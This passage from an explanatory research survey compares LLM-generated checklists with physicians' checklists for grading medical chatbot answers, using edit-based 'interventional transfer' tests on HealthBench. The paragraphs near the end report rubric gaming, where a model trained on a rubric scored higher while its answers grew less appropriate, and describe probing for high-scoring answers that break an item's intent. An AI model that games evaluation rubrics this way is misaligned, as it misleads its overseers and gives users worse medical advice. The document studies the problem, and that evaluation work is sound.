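In October 2026, Skalnes and colleagues proposed *interventional transfer*, which uses such changes to compare two lists. A model edits a response so that it passes every item on one list, or fails every item, with as few other changes as possible. The researchers then score the edited response with the other list. If that list has $n$ items, and the response meets $m$ of them before the edit and $m'$ after it, the transfer is

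$$Q^{+} = \frac{m' - m}{n - m} \quad \text{for an edit to pass} \qquad\qquad Q^{-} = \frac{m - m'}{m} \quad \text{for an edit to fail}$$

$Q^+$ is the net share of unmet items that the response gains, and $Q^-$ is the net share of met items that it loses. For a whole dataset, the researchers add up the items across all questions before dividing.

Suppose an expert's list for the kitchen burn has five items: the response tells the user to cool the burn under running water, says for how long, explains when to see a doctor, warns against butter, and uses plain words. A response meets the first, fourth and fifth. A generated list has three items: the response gives first-aid advice, expresses sympathy, and offers further help. To pass the generated list, the model adds a kind sentence and an offer to answer questions. The response still misses the expert's other two items, so $Q^+$ is 0/2, or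 0. To fail the generated list, the model has to remove all the first-aid advice. The response then meets only the expert's item on plain words, so $Q^-$ is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67.

The same asymmetry appeared in the experiment. Skalnes and colleagues used 105 HealthBench questions. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the responses and made the edits. Qwen3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote a checklist for every question without seeing a response. The researchers reworded the physicians' penalties as positive items and ignored their point values.

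| Edit | Effect on the other list |
|---|---|
| Fail the generated list | The response lost 55% to 70% of the expert items it had met |
| Fail the expert list | It lost 40% to 65% of the generated items it had met |
| Pass the generated list | It gained 11% of the unmet expert items with Opus 5's lists, and no significant share with the other two |
| Pass the expert list | It gained a significant share of unmet generated items only with Qwen's lists |

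The 11% is a share of the unmet items, so the score rises by less than 11 percentage points. If a response meets 12 of an expert's 20 items, meeting 11% of the other eight would raise its score from 60% to about 64%.

Passing Qwen's lists brought no improvement on the experts' lists, but the existing tests had not shown this. On four measures of overlap and agreement, all three sets of lists scored between 0.3 and 0.75, and most differences between them were too small to be reliable.

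A likely explanation is that any list-writer thinks of the obvious requirements, which a strong model already meets, while the requirements it doesn't meet vary more from writer to writer. To examine this, the researchers edited responses to change whether they passed a generated item, one item at a time. When they edited a response to pass an item it had failed, its results on the expert list stayed the same for 82% to 87% of items. When they edited a response to fail an item it had passed, its results stayed the same for only 47% to 57% of items.

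But an edit to fail a whole generated list changed 339 words on average and left the response at 42% of its original length, while an edit to pass one changed only 78 words. Cutting more than half of a good response would lower its score on almost any sensible list. Deleting the same number of words at random would have shown how much of the drop came from length alone. The single-item edits are better evidence, because an edit to fail one item left the response at 92% of its original length and the asymmetry remained. The asymmetry also appeared with responses from most of the other models tested, but not with those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

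If editing a response doesn't change its checklist result, the checklist may be fine and the judge may have missed the edit. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) made small edits to texts and tested seven judges. They scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts when the meaning stayed the same, but only 0.319 for changing them when the meaning changed. They detected edits that made a claim cover more cases, but mostly missed edits that made a claim more certain, such as changing "may help" to "helps".

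### Monitoring and training

A company might use a generated list to check whether an update has made a chatbot worse, and the results support this for large declines. Responses that failed every item on either the generated list or the experts' list usually did much worse on the other list too. The lists from DeepSeek V4 Flash detected bad responses better than those from the more capable Opus 5. But failing every item is an extreme change. A wrong dose changes only a few characters, and even physicians' lists missed most such errors, so a steady score on a generated list is no evidence that doses are still correct.

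Using a generated list as a training target is riskier. Training pushes a model toward passing every item, and for two of the three generators, passing every item brought no reliable gain on the experts' list. This result may understate how much training can help weaker models, since small models trained on generated lists did improve on HealthBench's physician-written lists in the experiments described earlier. Weaker models still fail many of the obvious requirements that all lists share, while GPT-5.6 Terra already meets most of them. If this explains the difference, a generated list becomes less useful as a training target as the model improves.

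Even on an expert's list, a model can score higher without giving better answers. The model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained scored higher on HealthBench, but judges without the lists thought its answers had become slightly worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a more severe case in medical consultations. Training on a rubric raised coverage by 5 points, but appropriateness, measured on items not used in training, fell by 28 points to less than half its starting level. Two judges from different companies compared the answers without any rubric, and both preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them.

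An evaluator can look for such weaknesses before training begins. *PReMISE* (2026) tests for them separately, because its checks on reliability and agreement with human preferences use only ordinary responses. It searches for responses that score highly but violate what an item was meant to require. Under the burn rubric, for example, a response might wrongly advise the user to wait until large blisters have burst before seeing a doctor. If the judge still awards the points for explaining when to see a doctor, the writer knows to add the correct signs to the item.
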